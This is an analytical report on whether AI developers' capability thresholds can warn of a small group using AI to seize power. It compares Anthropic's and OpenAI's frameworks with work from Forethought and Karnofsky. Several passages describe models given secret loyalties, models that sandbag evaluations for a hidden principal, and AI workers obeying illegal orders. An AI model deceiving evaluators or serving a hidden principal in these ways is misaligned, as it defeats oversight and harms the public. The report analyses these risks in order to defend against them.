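# Whether Capability Thresholds Can Capture the Risk of AI-Enabled Power Concentration

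## How capability thresholds work and what AI-enabled power concentration means

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, manage severe risks mainly with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer says a model needs extra safeguards. For example, if a model could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon, the developer promises strong filters on its outputs and strong security around the model itself. Developers publish their thresholds and safeguards in documents with various names, which this report calls "safety frameworks".

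AI-enabled power concentration is the risk that a very small group, such as the executives of an AI company or a head of state with a few loyal officials, will use AI to gain power over everyone else that no institution can check or undo. Members of such a group may run the company that built the model, in which case they would not need to steal it or trick it into helping.

### The parts of a threshold

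METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The best introduction to the reasoning behind capability thresholds is Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea the year before, uses the term "if-then commitment" for a promise that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. Part of the appeal is political. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can sign alongside someone who thinks they will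 never arrive, because the sceptic thinks the promise will require little beyond some testing.

Karnofsky's worked example begins with an imagined harm. Few people have the expertise to make chemical and biological weapons, and a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would greatly increase the number of people able to make one. Karnofsky calls the ability to watch for in this scenario the tripwire. It is the ability to advise a malicious person, back and forth, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The tripwire has to describe how much further a particular sort of person gets with the model than without it, so "knows a lot of biology" would not work as one.

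Developers have written that comparison into their thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which METR reproduces, concerns meaningful help to a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree, and another for models that let a well-funded team design a new weapon when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline there is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

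The harder step is finding out whether a given model has crossed the threshold. A decisive experiment would give reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise some time, money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that has everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Testers can set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel to learn where novices get stuck. They can also just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which is what most testers were doing in 2024.

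Question sets are easier than the dangerous task itself, so they are much better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be much use as a weapons adviser, but one that does well might still be useless in a laboratory. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly, or overrate it because it has memorised the answers. To allow for these errors, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

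The safeguard in the example requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting weapons advice. The developer must also store the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Filters alone are not enough, because anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice means pausing development before a model reaches the threshold. For its lower biological threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers that catch dangerous exchanges, rewards for people who report ways around them, and a set of security controls. It also exempts some trusted users from the classifiers, so even in the standard case some people get a less restricted model than the public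 does.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the same structure in risk-management terms. A measurable indicator of risk is paired with a measurable indicator of control, and when the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. Each pair should rest on a model of how the harm would occur and a stated amount of risk the company will accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining that amount, so the level that counts as crossing a threshold depends largely on the company's judgement.

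Thresholds sometimes change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on its upcoming model Astra after finding that it might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level, and said that the model required stronger safeguards.

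If-then commitments vary in how binding they are, though. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to taking the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the governance research institute GovAI, accepts that candour is better than promises a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

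### What the frameworks track

The dangers listed most often are help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and automated AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers those three, along with chemical weapons; OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. According to METR's December 2025 survey, Google DeepMind's framework also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, still listed as current on 2 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none for hacking. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, singles out four risks: chemical,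 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 with the Code and Californian law in mind, so it has headings for manipulation and loss of control. None of these lists has a category for a seizure of power by the developer or by a government.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to addressing AI-enabled power concentration. Anthropic justifies it partly by the prospect of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" and recommends controls on insiders, including the chief executive. But the controls on the chief executive are among its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

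Adding a new category would be difficult. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A seizure of power seems plausible, severe, and irreversible enough to meet those criteria. The main obstacle is measurability, since it is far from clear what one would measure. Companies also aren't looking very hard for dangers outside their lists. Stelling and colleagues found that most score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

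The law also focuses on capabilities, though not exclusively. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories of the EU Code must also define their risk tiers by model capabilities, but in the wording that METR quotes, they may add "other suitable metrics". That phrase would probably allow a company to consider who controls a system as well as what the system can do.

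### What counts as power concentration

Power is unevenly spread in every society, so a definition that covered every monopoly and strongman would be useless for deciding when to raise an alarm. Stead and Hobbs aim for a narrower one in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist. Extreme concentration then has three components: AI enables one actor or a few to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

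A company that grows very rich from AI but still loses lawsuits and pays its taxes meets only part of this definition. A dictatorship whose power does not depend on AI falls outside it, however brutal.

AI changes entrenchment more than it changes the other components. Rulers have always depended on generals and officials who might turn on them, soldiers who might refuse an order, and workers who might strike. If AI systems do those jobs, the people who used to do them lose their leverage. Stead and Hobbs add that a leader's death, which has ended many regimes, may matter less if the leader's values persist in the systems that run the state.

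An early warning has to focus on the acquisition of power, because by the time entrenchment or mass disempowerment is visible, the warning is late. Stead and Hobbs describe three ways an actor could acquire power. It may have better models than anyone else. It may have better access to hardware, which is already concentrated: by their figures, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Or it may have the same AI as everyone else but combine it with something others lack, such as a security service that can arrest people.

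### Three risk factors

The most detailed account of how a small group might use AI to seize power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It has a narrower subject than Stead and Hobbs, the takeover of a state by a few people or even one person, including in an established democracy. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that runs in millions of copies. Such AI was well beyond any existing system when the paper was written in April 2025, but it is less remote now. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a November 2026 filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, though it based this on what it expects from future models.

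**A workforce loyal to one leader.** Human staff can refuse illegal orders, and historically their reluctance to obey them has been one of the main checks on power. AI staff could lack that reluctance. In Forethought's military scenario, nobody needs to be plotting anything at the start. As tension with a rival state rises, the armed forces buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for the robots to obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but in the rush nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will obey an illegal order. Writing a better rule is hard because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal.

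An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Forethought considers executives of AI companies the most likely to create such systems. An executive whose researchers are mostly AI systems could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and the army would eventually use one of them in its drones. Forethought concedes that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, and that detection methods will also improve. The dispute is therefore over whether auditors will be able to detect secret loyalties in more advanced models. They might fail if their own AI is weaker than the developer's, or if they cannot see enough of the model's internals and training data.

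**Exclusive access.** A few people could have access to AI capabilities that nobody else can match. Forethought grants that a takeover would still be hard if everyone had equally powerful AI, because different actors could hold each other in check. The danger comes from unequal access. A gap can open between AI projects because training costs rise, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research may pull away from the rest, or because a government merges the field into one national project. A gap can also open inside a project if the company withholds its most dangerous capabilities from the public and most staff, for good safety reasons, while the chief executive or a head of state insists on unrestricted use. Automation makes this worse because human researchers, who need the best models to do their work, can lose access once AI does that work.

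The loyalty problems become serious mainly when institutions such as the army use AI on a large scale. Exclusive access can be dangerous before then, because a group could use it to design its own weapons or plan a conventional coup. It can also contribute to both loyalty problems, since someone with sole use of the best research AI can plant loyalties that outsiders lack the tools to find. A secretly loyal model can in turn create exclusive access by working at full strength for its hidden principal and covertly underperforming for everyone else, even though the whole country appears to share the same model.

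These claims rest on argument and scenarios because no AI-enabled coup has happened. Forethought's historical evidence concerns ordinary coups, some of which succeeded with only a few battalions because those battalions could keep other forces from stepping in. This makes it more plausible that controlling a fraction of an automated army would be enough for a coup, but it is not evidence of how likely anyone is to get that control.

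### Sudden seizure and gradual concentration

A coup can be over in a day. Forethought also considers a slower process, democratic backsliding, in which a leader weakens the checks on their power through a series of steps that may each be legal or arguably legal. The leader could use AI to plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find weak points in the constitution.

Stead and Hobbs also draw a distinction based on speed, but theirs concerns how quickly an advantage in AI arises. It may build up over years as one country or company extends its lead, come rapidly if self-improving AI puts one developer far ahead of the others, or be instantaneous if someone hacks a system or seizes it by force. Gaining an advantage in AI is separate from using it to take power, and each can be fast or slow. For example, a lead built over a decade could be used to stage a coup in an afternoon.

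Some gradual cases fall outside all three risk factors. Stead and Hobbs mention a developer that makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market works. This case involves no secret loyalties, no one is shut out of the model, and there is no obvious point at which a warning should have been triggered.

### Can thresholds handle it?

A capability threshold needs a harm, an ability that could lead to it, and a test for that ability. For a seizure of power, the harm is clear enough, and the ability could be automated labour and research, hacking, persuasion, strategic planning, or some mixture of them. The test is harder to design. In biology, testers compare what a novice could do with and without the model. The same comparison for a president or a chief executive has no obvious baseline, because such people start with very different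 amounts of power, and what they can do with a model depends partly on what everyone else has.

Designing the safeguard is harder still. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard at that level had to withstand. It explained in the policy's changelog that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, so the relatively few employees who could steal one hardly change the risk. That seems reasonable for biological weapons, but with power concentration the danger is a few insiders, and the company that applies the safeguard may be the party that needs restraining. Can a threshold on what a model can do give useful warning that a small group is about to gain unchecked power, or does the warning have to depend on who has the model and who does not?

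## Why a capability test may miss exclusive possession

A capability test measures what one model can do. Power, on the definition that Stead and Hobbs take from Weber, also depends on how well other people can resist. Suppose a company has a model that is excellent at law, hacking and strategy. The model's test result will be the same whether or not other people have models as good. But the company may be no stronger than before if everyone who might oppose it has an equally good model, and it may be able to do much as it likes if nobody else has anything close.

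Developers accept that capability and risk are different. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk", though a more direct one than the computing power that goes into a model.

For biological weapons, a capability test is a fairly good proxy for risk. A novice who can make a pathogen with a model's help can release it whether or not anyone else has that model, and each extra person with access is one more who might try. Hacking is less clear-cut, because defenders can use the same model to find and patch weaknesses. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore suggests assessing how much a model helps attackers and defenders before releasing it widely. With power concentration, wider access usually reduces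 the risk, since each holder can act as a check on the others. A capability test misses this effect because the model's score is the same however many people have access.

### Three worlds with one threshold

Suppose testers could score every model from 0 to 100 on the abilities that help with seizing power, and developers had agreed on a threshold of 75.

| | Best model | Next best | Who can use the best model | Threshold at 75 |
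|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | about 80 | about 80 (five developers are level) | the public | fires |
| World B | 80 | 50 | ten people | fires |
| World C | 70 | 30 | the leader alone | does not fire |

In world A, a chief executive who tried to use the model against the government would face officials, journalists and four rival companies with models just as good. In world B, the ten people with access would face opponents whose best AI is far worse, and who might not know that the better model exists. The model crosses the threshold in both worlds, so a developer that follows its safety framework applies the same safeguards in each. In world C, the model doesn't cross the threshold, although the leader is further ahead than in world B.

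Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to trigger in world C, at 70 or below, also triggers in world A, where the models score 80. Better testing doesn't help either, since every score in the example is already accurate.

The same model can also move from one world to the other while its score stays at 80. Forethought notes that companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. During those months, a developer with a large lead is in something like world B. It moves towards world A as it releases the model and its rivals catch up. A few months may not matter much when progress is slow, but Forethought expects the same delay to create an enormous gap once AI speeds up AI research. Karnofsky similarly worries that a company or country a few months ahead could upset the balance of power.

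The example assumes that a lead in AI ability turns into a lead in power, which is still disputed. A thirty-point lead might be decisive in hacking but worth very little in a constitutional court. Forethought itself says it's unclear how much better than humans AI will be at political campaigning, deal-making and strategy. If skilled people are already near the limit of what is possible in those fields, the ten people in world B have less of an advantage than the scores suggest.

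World A may also be less safe than it looks. Stead and Hobbs point out that AI could favour attackers over defenders, in which case whoever struck first would have the advantage even if both sides had equal models. People with equal models may also have very unequal computing power. Forethought estimates that an AI company in 2030 could run millions or even billions of copies of a model as efficient as the human brain. A rival that could run only a thousand copies of the same model would not be much of a check on that company, and testing a single copy would not reveal the difference between them.

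A more optimistic objection is that world B won't last. In its 2026 cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. That seems reasonable for gaps between companies, at least while research is still fairly open. It's less reassuring about gaps within a company, where executives may use a model without restrictions while everyone else gets a filtered version. Somebody could also use the lead before it closes.

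### Who runs the test, and what follows from it

When a company tests a model for biological risk, the expected misuser is someone outside the company. With power concentration, the people most likely to misuse the model include the company's leaders, who see the results before anyone outside does. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This arrangement is sensible if the leaders are careful and the danger comes from outside, but if the leaders are the danger, they mainly learn from a high score what capability they now have.

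People with exclusive access to a capability may also be able to hide it. Forethought describes a model that is secretly loyal to certain people, who instruct it to do badly on tests. OpenAI studies deliberate underperformance, which it calls sandbagging, and proposes either finding testing methods that overcome it or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability. But OpenAI would apply these remedies itself, so although they protect the company from a deceptive model, they do little to protect everyone else if an executive is behind the deception.

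This problem is probably modest while large teams of people test the models and the company publishes the results, because a chief executive would find it hard to falsify a test report without some staff noticing. But Forethought expects that once AI research is fully automated, a small group could develop more advanced models without involving any other humans. There might then be no staff to notice a false report.

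Another difficulty is that much of the work of gaining power is legal. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask how to release a pathogen, so a developer can block such requests without turning away many legitimate users. But lobbying, campaigning and litigation are ordinary jobs. Forethought says that there is no sharp line between this work and some misuse, and that the pattern may become visible only over many sessions. It also notes that governments rarely use their legal powers in full because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce existing laws against opponents and leave supporters alone, and each case might look sound on its own. This would require a model that can read statutes and draft documents, which any good office assistant must do, so every useful model would cross a threshold based on those abilities.

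OpenAI keeps persuasion out of its capability thresholds. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company handles it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. These measures govern use, and they only work if someone can monitor the user. Forethought recommends a similar approach inside companies, where reviewers would check logged requests to a model against the official duties of the people who made them. The reviewers would learn who was asking and why, which no test of the model could show them.

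The usual response to crossing a threshold can make exclusive possession more likely. METR lists the common mitigations as securing the model weights and limiting deployment, and both tend to reduce the number of people who can use a model at full strength. Suppose that all five developers in world A cross the threshold, withdraw their models from the public and restrict access to a few trusted staff. This is not yet world B, because five groups can still watch one another. World B would result if four of them then paused development as they promised and the fifth carried on. It would also result if the government merged all five into one secure project, which could happen even if every developer kept its promises.

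Even withholding a model from everyone can lead to exclusive possession. Forethought warns that if nobody is supposed to have a dangerous capability, the guardrails have to be impossible to get around, because whoever gets around them becomes the only holder. Karnofsky similarly argues that if developers ban political persuasion, the main users will be people willing to break the rules, so in some cases the best safeguard may be to allow it widely. But Karnofsky adds that wide permission could make it easier to turn money or computing power into political power. Protecting model weights from thieves also conflicts with keeping power spread out.

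Safety frameworks can take account of what other developers have. OpenAI says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements after confirming that the risks have changed and saying so publicly. But when it announced this rule, it did not mention a similar one for cases where OpenAI itself is far ahead.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria date from April 2025 and still seem to be in use. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) outlines changes to monitoring, alignment and security for the framework rewrite announced in August,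 none of which concerns who holds a system. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still covers the same three tracked categories.

To count as plausible, a risk needs an identifiable causal path to severe harm, within a capability area and with frontier AI as the enabler. Forethought describes several paths to a coup, but placing one in a "capability area" is harder, because a path that starts with ten people having sole use of a model doesn't belong to hacking, strategy or any other single ability.

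A risk meets the measurability criterion if there are evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Power concentration fails this criterion because testers could measure a model's hacking and strategy skills perfectly and still not know whether they were in world A or world B. Someone could try to measure the capability lead or count the holders, but neither is an evaluation of a model's capabilities, which the criterion requires.

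OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A bloodless coup in a growing economy might cause neither, though most people would agree that the permanent loss of self-government is among the worst political outcomes. The coup would meet the definition only through later harms, such as the atrocities that Forethought fears from a ruler who no longer needs human supporters. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the harm has to arise from a single incident. A leader who weakens the courts over five years may never cause such an incident. The framework also mentions undermining democratic processes, under manipulation, but OpenAI describes its approach to that category as exploratory.

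An outcome is "net new" if it could not have been achieved with the tools of 2021 at that scale, at that cost, or by that kind of actor. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but a coup by a software executive with no soldiers would count as net new because of the kind of actor involved. A president who wears down the constitution with the help of AI lawyers is a weaker case, because presidents have done it with human lawyers. Because the comparison is with 2021, the criterion gives the same result in worlds A and B.

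A sudden coup clearly meets the last criterion, because people feel its effects at once and it may be impossible to undo. But when power is concentrated gradually, each step looks remediable, because a court can reverse one unlawful decree and voters can remove one official. By the time the damage as a whole is beyond remedy, it is too late for an early warning to help.

A sudden AI-enabled coup therefore does reasonably well on every criterion except measurability, provided OpenAI interprets severity broadly. Gradual concentration does worse. Failing any one of the five criteria keeps a risk off the list. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. In the framework's defence, a company can't prepare in detail for every possible harm, and requiring risks to be measurable makes it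 harder to change the standard later.

OpenAI also has "research categories" for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. The April 2025 list has five, including long-range autonomy, sandbagging and nuclear weapons, but not power concentration. Power concentration would fit awkwardly, because the research categories are also areas of capability. Still, adding it to the list would be the easiest first step, since OpenAI commits to developing a threat model for each research category and, where feasible, publishing summaries of its findings.

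### Karnofsky's criteria for a tripwire

Karnofsky gives five criteria for choosing the capability that triggers an if-then commitment, called the tripwire. A good tripwire has a plausible threat model, requires safeguards that are hard to put in place, could lead to very great damage without them, can be tested for definitively, and might arrive fairly soon.

Karnofsky's threat model generally assumes that many people have access to the capability. He asks what would happen if a model with the capability were "widely deployed" without safeguards, and elsewhere imagines human-level experts that can be copied and made available to many users. Someone who asked only that question could miss the danger of a model that ten people keep to themselves. But Karnofsky doesn't always make this assumption. His proposed tripwire for automated AI research is based partly on the danger of one company or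 country getting ahead, and a tripwire for finding software flaws mentions a state that uses stolen weights in private. Dropping the words "widely deployed" from the question would be a small change, and the test would then cover power concentration.

Karnofsky wants tripwires to be used for risks whose safeguards are difficult, because there is no need to wait for a tripwire if the remedy is quick and easy. Some remedies for power concentration are fairly easy, such as logging how executives use internal models or publishing the rules that a model follows. By Karnofsky's reasoning, companies should do those now. Others are much harder. Forethought wants security that holds against a company's most senior insiders, and outside auditors with access to a model's internals and training data. For these remedies, power concentration meets Karnofsky's difficulty criterion, because they could slow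 research and expose trade secrets.

When assessing damage, Karnofsky looks for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion, even after society has had time to respond. AI-assisted fraud might not meet this standard because banks would improve their defences after the early cases. Society would have less chance to adapt after a successful coup, since the new rulers could disable the institutions that would respond. The harm from a coup is hard to price, but Karnofsky accepts a persuasion tripwire while admitting that the harm of undermining an election is also hard to quantify, and it would be odd to be stricter about a coup.

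The most troublesome requirement is that a tripwire should guide the design of a "limit eval", Karnofsky's term for the hardest and most realistic test that anyone could run in principle. For hacking, experts from a middling state programme would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. A similar test for a seizure of power might have one team try to take over a simulated government while another team tries to stop it. The organisers would have to decide which AI to give the defenders. If they gave both teams the same model, they would be testing world A, and if they gave the defenders last year's model, they would be testing something closer to world B. Such a test could be very informative, but its result would describe a contest between particular holders of AI rather than a property of one model.

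Forethought proposes a realistic exercise in which a red team tries to get hold of a model without guardrails and to plant secret loyalties in the company's systems. It is a good idea, though it mostly tests the company's defences.

Karnofsky mostly considers AI that has abilities comparable to those of human experts and works remotely, without a body. Forethought's scenarios go further, to AI that surpasses the best experts and in some cases controls robots. Parts of the danger could arrive earlier, since hacking and political strategy need no robots. A company can create exclusive access in an afternoon by cancelling accounts, without any new capability.

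Power concentration comes closer to meeting Karnofsky's criteria for a good tripwire than OpenAI's criteria for a tracked category. Karnofsky is willing to count harms without a dollar figure, and his assumption of wide deployment is easy to drop. The remaining obstacle is his requirement for a definitive test, which is close to the OpenAI criterion that power concentration fails.

### Capability as a necessary condition

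The best defence of capability thresholds is that they can show when exclusive possession of a model would become dangerous, and so when other protections have to be ready, even though they can't show whether any group has exclusive possession. A weak model is harmless even if only one group has it, so AI must reach some level of capability before it can help anyone seize power.

Forethought, which has done the most to develop the argument about exclusive access, also relies on this reasoning. It wants protections in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and it asks developers and auditors to test for military research ability so that oversight can increase with that ability. One can consistently believe that the danger depends on the lead and use capability to decide when protections are needed.

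A threshold used this way should be low. If 60 is the lowest score at which a model could help anyone seize power, a threshold of 60 is crossed in all three worlds and misses no dangerous case, but it raises a false alarm in world A. How much that matters depends on the response it triggers. Outside audits and a rule that two people must approve certain requests would be a nuisance in world A but would do little harm. Withdrawing the model from the public would remove the broad access that made world A relatively safe. So the defence works much better for thresholds that put checks on holders than for thresholds that restrict everyone else.

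Finding the lowest dangerous score is hard because it depends on what other people have. A model that scores 70 might be enough for a coup when everyone else is at 30, but nearly useless when everyone else is at 80. To be safe, a developer would have to set the threshold at the score that would be dangerous against people with no good AI, which many public models might already exceed. There is also no single ability that every route to a coup requires. Forethought describes coups by hacking military robots, by building weapons in secret, and by conventional politics with better advice. Each route requires some capability, but a usable threshold has to name the capability, and a separate threshold for each route would multiply the false alarms.

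The case of Astra shows that a threshold may leave little time to put safeguards in place. When OpenAI raised the alarm on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its framework specified no safeguards for the Critical level and only required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified some. Eleven days later, OpenAI was still rebuilding its research environments, and a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to meet the new security standard. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the workloads it monitored.

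This response was real and expensive, so it counts in favour of thresholds. But OpenAI had to build the protections after the threshold was triggered. Engineers can isolate a computer network in weeks, but power concentration calls for something closer to new terms in government contracts, a law on internal deployment or an audit body with its own experts, which would probably take years.

A capability threshold also triggers a warning only once, when a model first crosses it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking and High for both AI self-improvement and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so the hacking threshold can't trigger another warning. If the company later cut access from millions of people to ten, the model's capability scores would not change.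 The High level for self-improvement requires only security controls, which protect the model from theft but don't determine who inside the company may direct it.

A developer that wants to use capabilities to decide when to act therefore needs one that appears before the others and matters on many routes to concentrated power. Karnofsky thinks that automated AI research may come before automated research in other fields, because developers are working on it directly and experiments give quick results. Automated AI research is also unusual because its holder could use it to widen their lead.

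## Automated labour and automated research as warning signs

Forethought argues that leaders who replace their staff with AI no longer need the cooperation of people who could refuse, leak or strike. That makes automated labour an obvious candidate for a warning sign of power concentration. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no threshold for automated labour in general, but each has one for automated AI research.

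### How AI labour removes the need for cooperation

Leaks are probably the first check on power to weaken. Large secret projects are hard to run because one objector among hundreds of staff can expose them. Forethought describes a group that uses AI to develop autonomous weapons without any human researchers who might blow the whistle. The group would need only AI that can do research and a few people who control it, not an automated army or civil service.

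People's ability to refuse orders lasts longer, because it depends on who staffs the institutions that carry them out. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks that those directives are legal. The press protests and officials resign, but the president replaces people with loyal AI systems anyway, and the courts allow it. Mass resignations would once have slowed the government down, but in this scenario AI systems can fill the vacant posts.

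Strikes and civil disobedience would be the last to lose their force, once AI could do most of the work that keeps an economy going. Forethought adds that by then a new ruler could replace even the people who helped with the coup.

However, Forethought doesn't expect AI workers to be blindly loyal by default, because there will be pressure, especially in government and the armed forces, to make them follow laws and ethical norms as well as orders. Robots that reliably refused to fire on protesters would be a stronger check on power than human soldiers, who sometimes fire.

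Forethought worries about the rules developers will write for AI systems. In its company scenario, a developer builds an AI system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that these would hurt productivity. The system will then follow unethical instructions as long as they are legal, which could include an instruction to give the next model a secret loyalty. The same amount of automation can therefore protect against a coup or enable one, depending on how a few people decide to train the system.

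### How many AI workers a company could run

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a model that matches a human worker. Each copy can work every hour of the year, about five times the hours of a full-time employee, so Forethought equates this workforce to 5 to 50 billion people.

The estimate depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs. Forethought assumes that a copy needs no more than a human brain does, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Nobody knows whether models will be that efficient by 2030. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computation, the company could run 1 to 10 million copies, equivalent to 5 to 50 million workers. That would still be more people than any army has, so the argument about power holds even if the estimate is far too high, provided that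 AI can do these jobs at all.

The number of copies is also only a rough guide to what they could achieve. Forethought expects them to think much faster than people, doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, and to have broader expertise. It concludes that a company could put far more labour into military research, hacking and strategic planning than the whole world does today. But a billion AI researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for experiments, so the pace of research would probably increase by a much smaller factor than the number of researchers.

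Automating the work of soldiers, builders and power-station staff requires robots, because the work is physical. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories make them in large numbers. But it accepts that robotics needs significant technical progress before robots can match people at every task. Until then, even a company with billions of AI workers would depend on people to keep its chips and electricity running.

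### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains", covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or disrupt the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

Anthropic currently tests only for the last of these. It argues that AI research probably suits current models best and is easier to assess, and that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. That reasoning is plausible, but a model that transformed weapons research while doing little for AI research would not trigger the threshold as Anthropic currently tests it. The gap doesn't seem to matter yet. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,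 Anthropic was not worried that Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time of release, would dramatically accelerate research in energy, weapons or robotics.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The doubling test is met if AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and if it is plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

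Doubling the rate of AI progress squares the yearly gain, because progress multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, a developer's normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together have the effect of a 9x increase in scale. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so the increase is 81x (9 × 9), not 18x. Anthropic distinguishes this from making researchers twice as productive, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

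Anthropic has changed the threshold several times. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research and one for a dramatic acceleration in progress. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy, which has no separate level for entry-level work and describes the remaining test as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take this as either faster progress or more productive researchers, so Anthropic added the 81x example in April.

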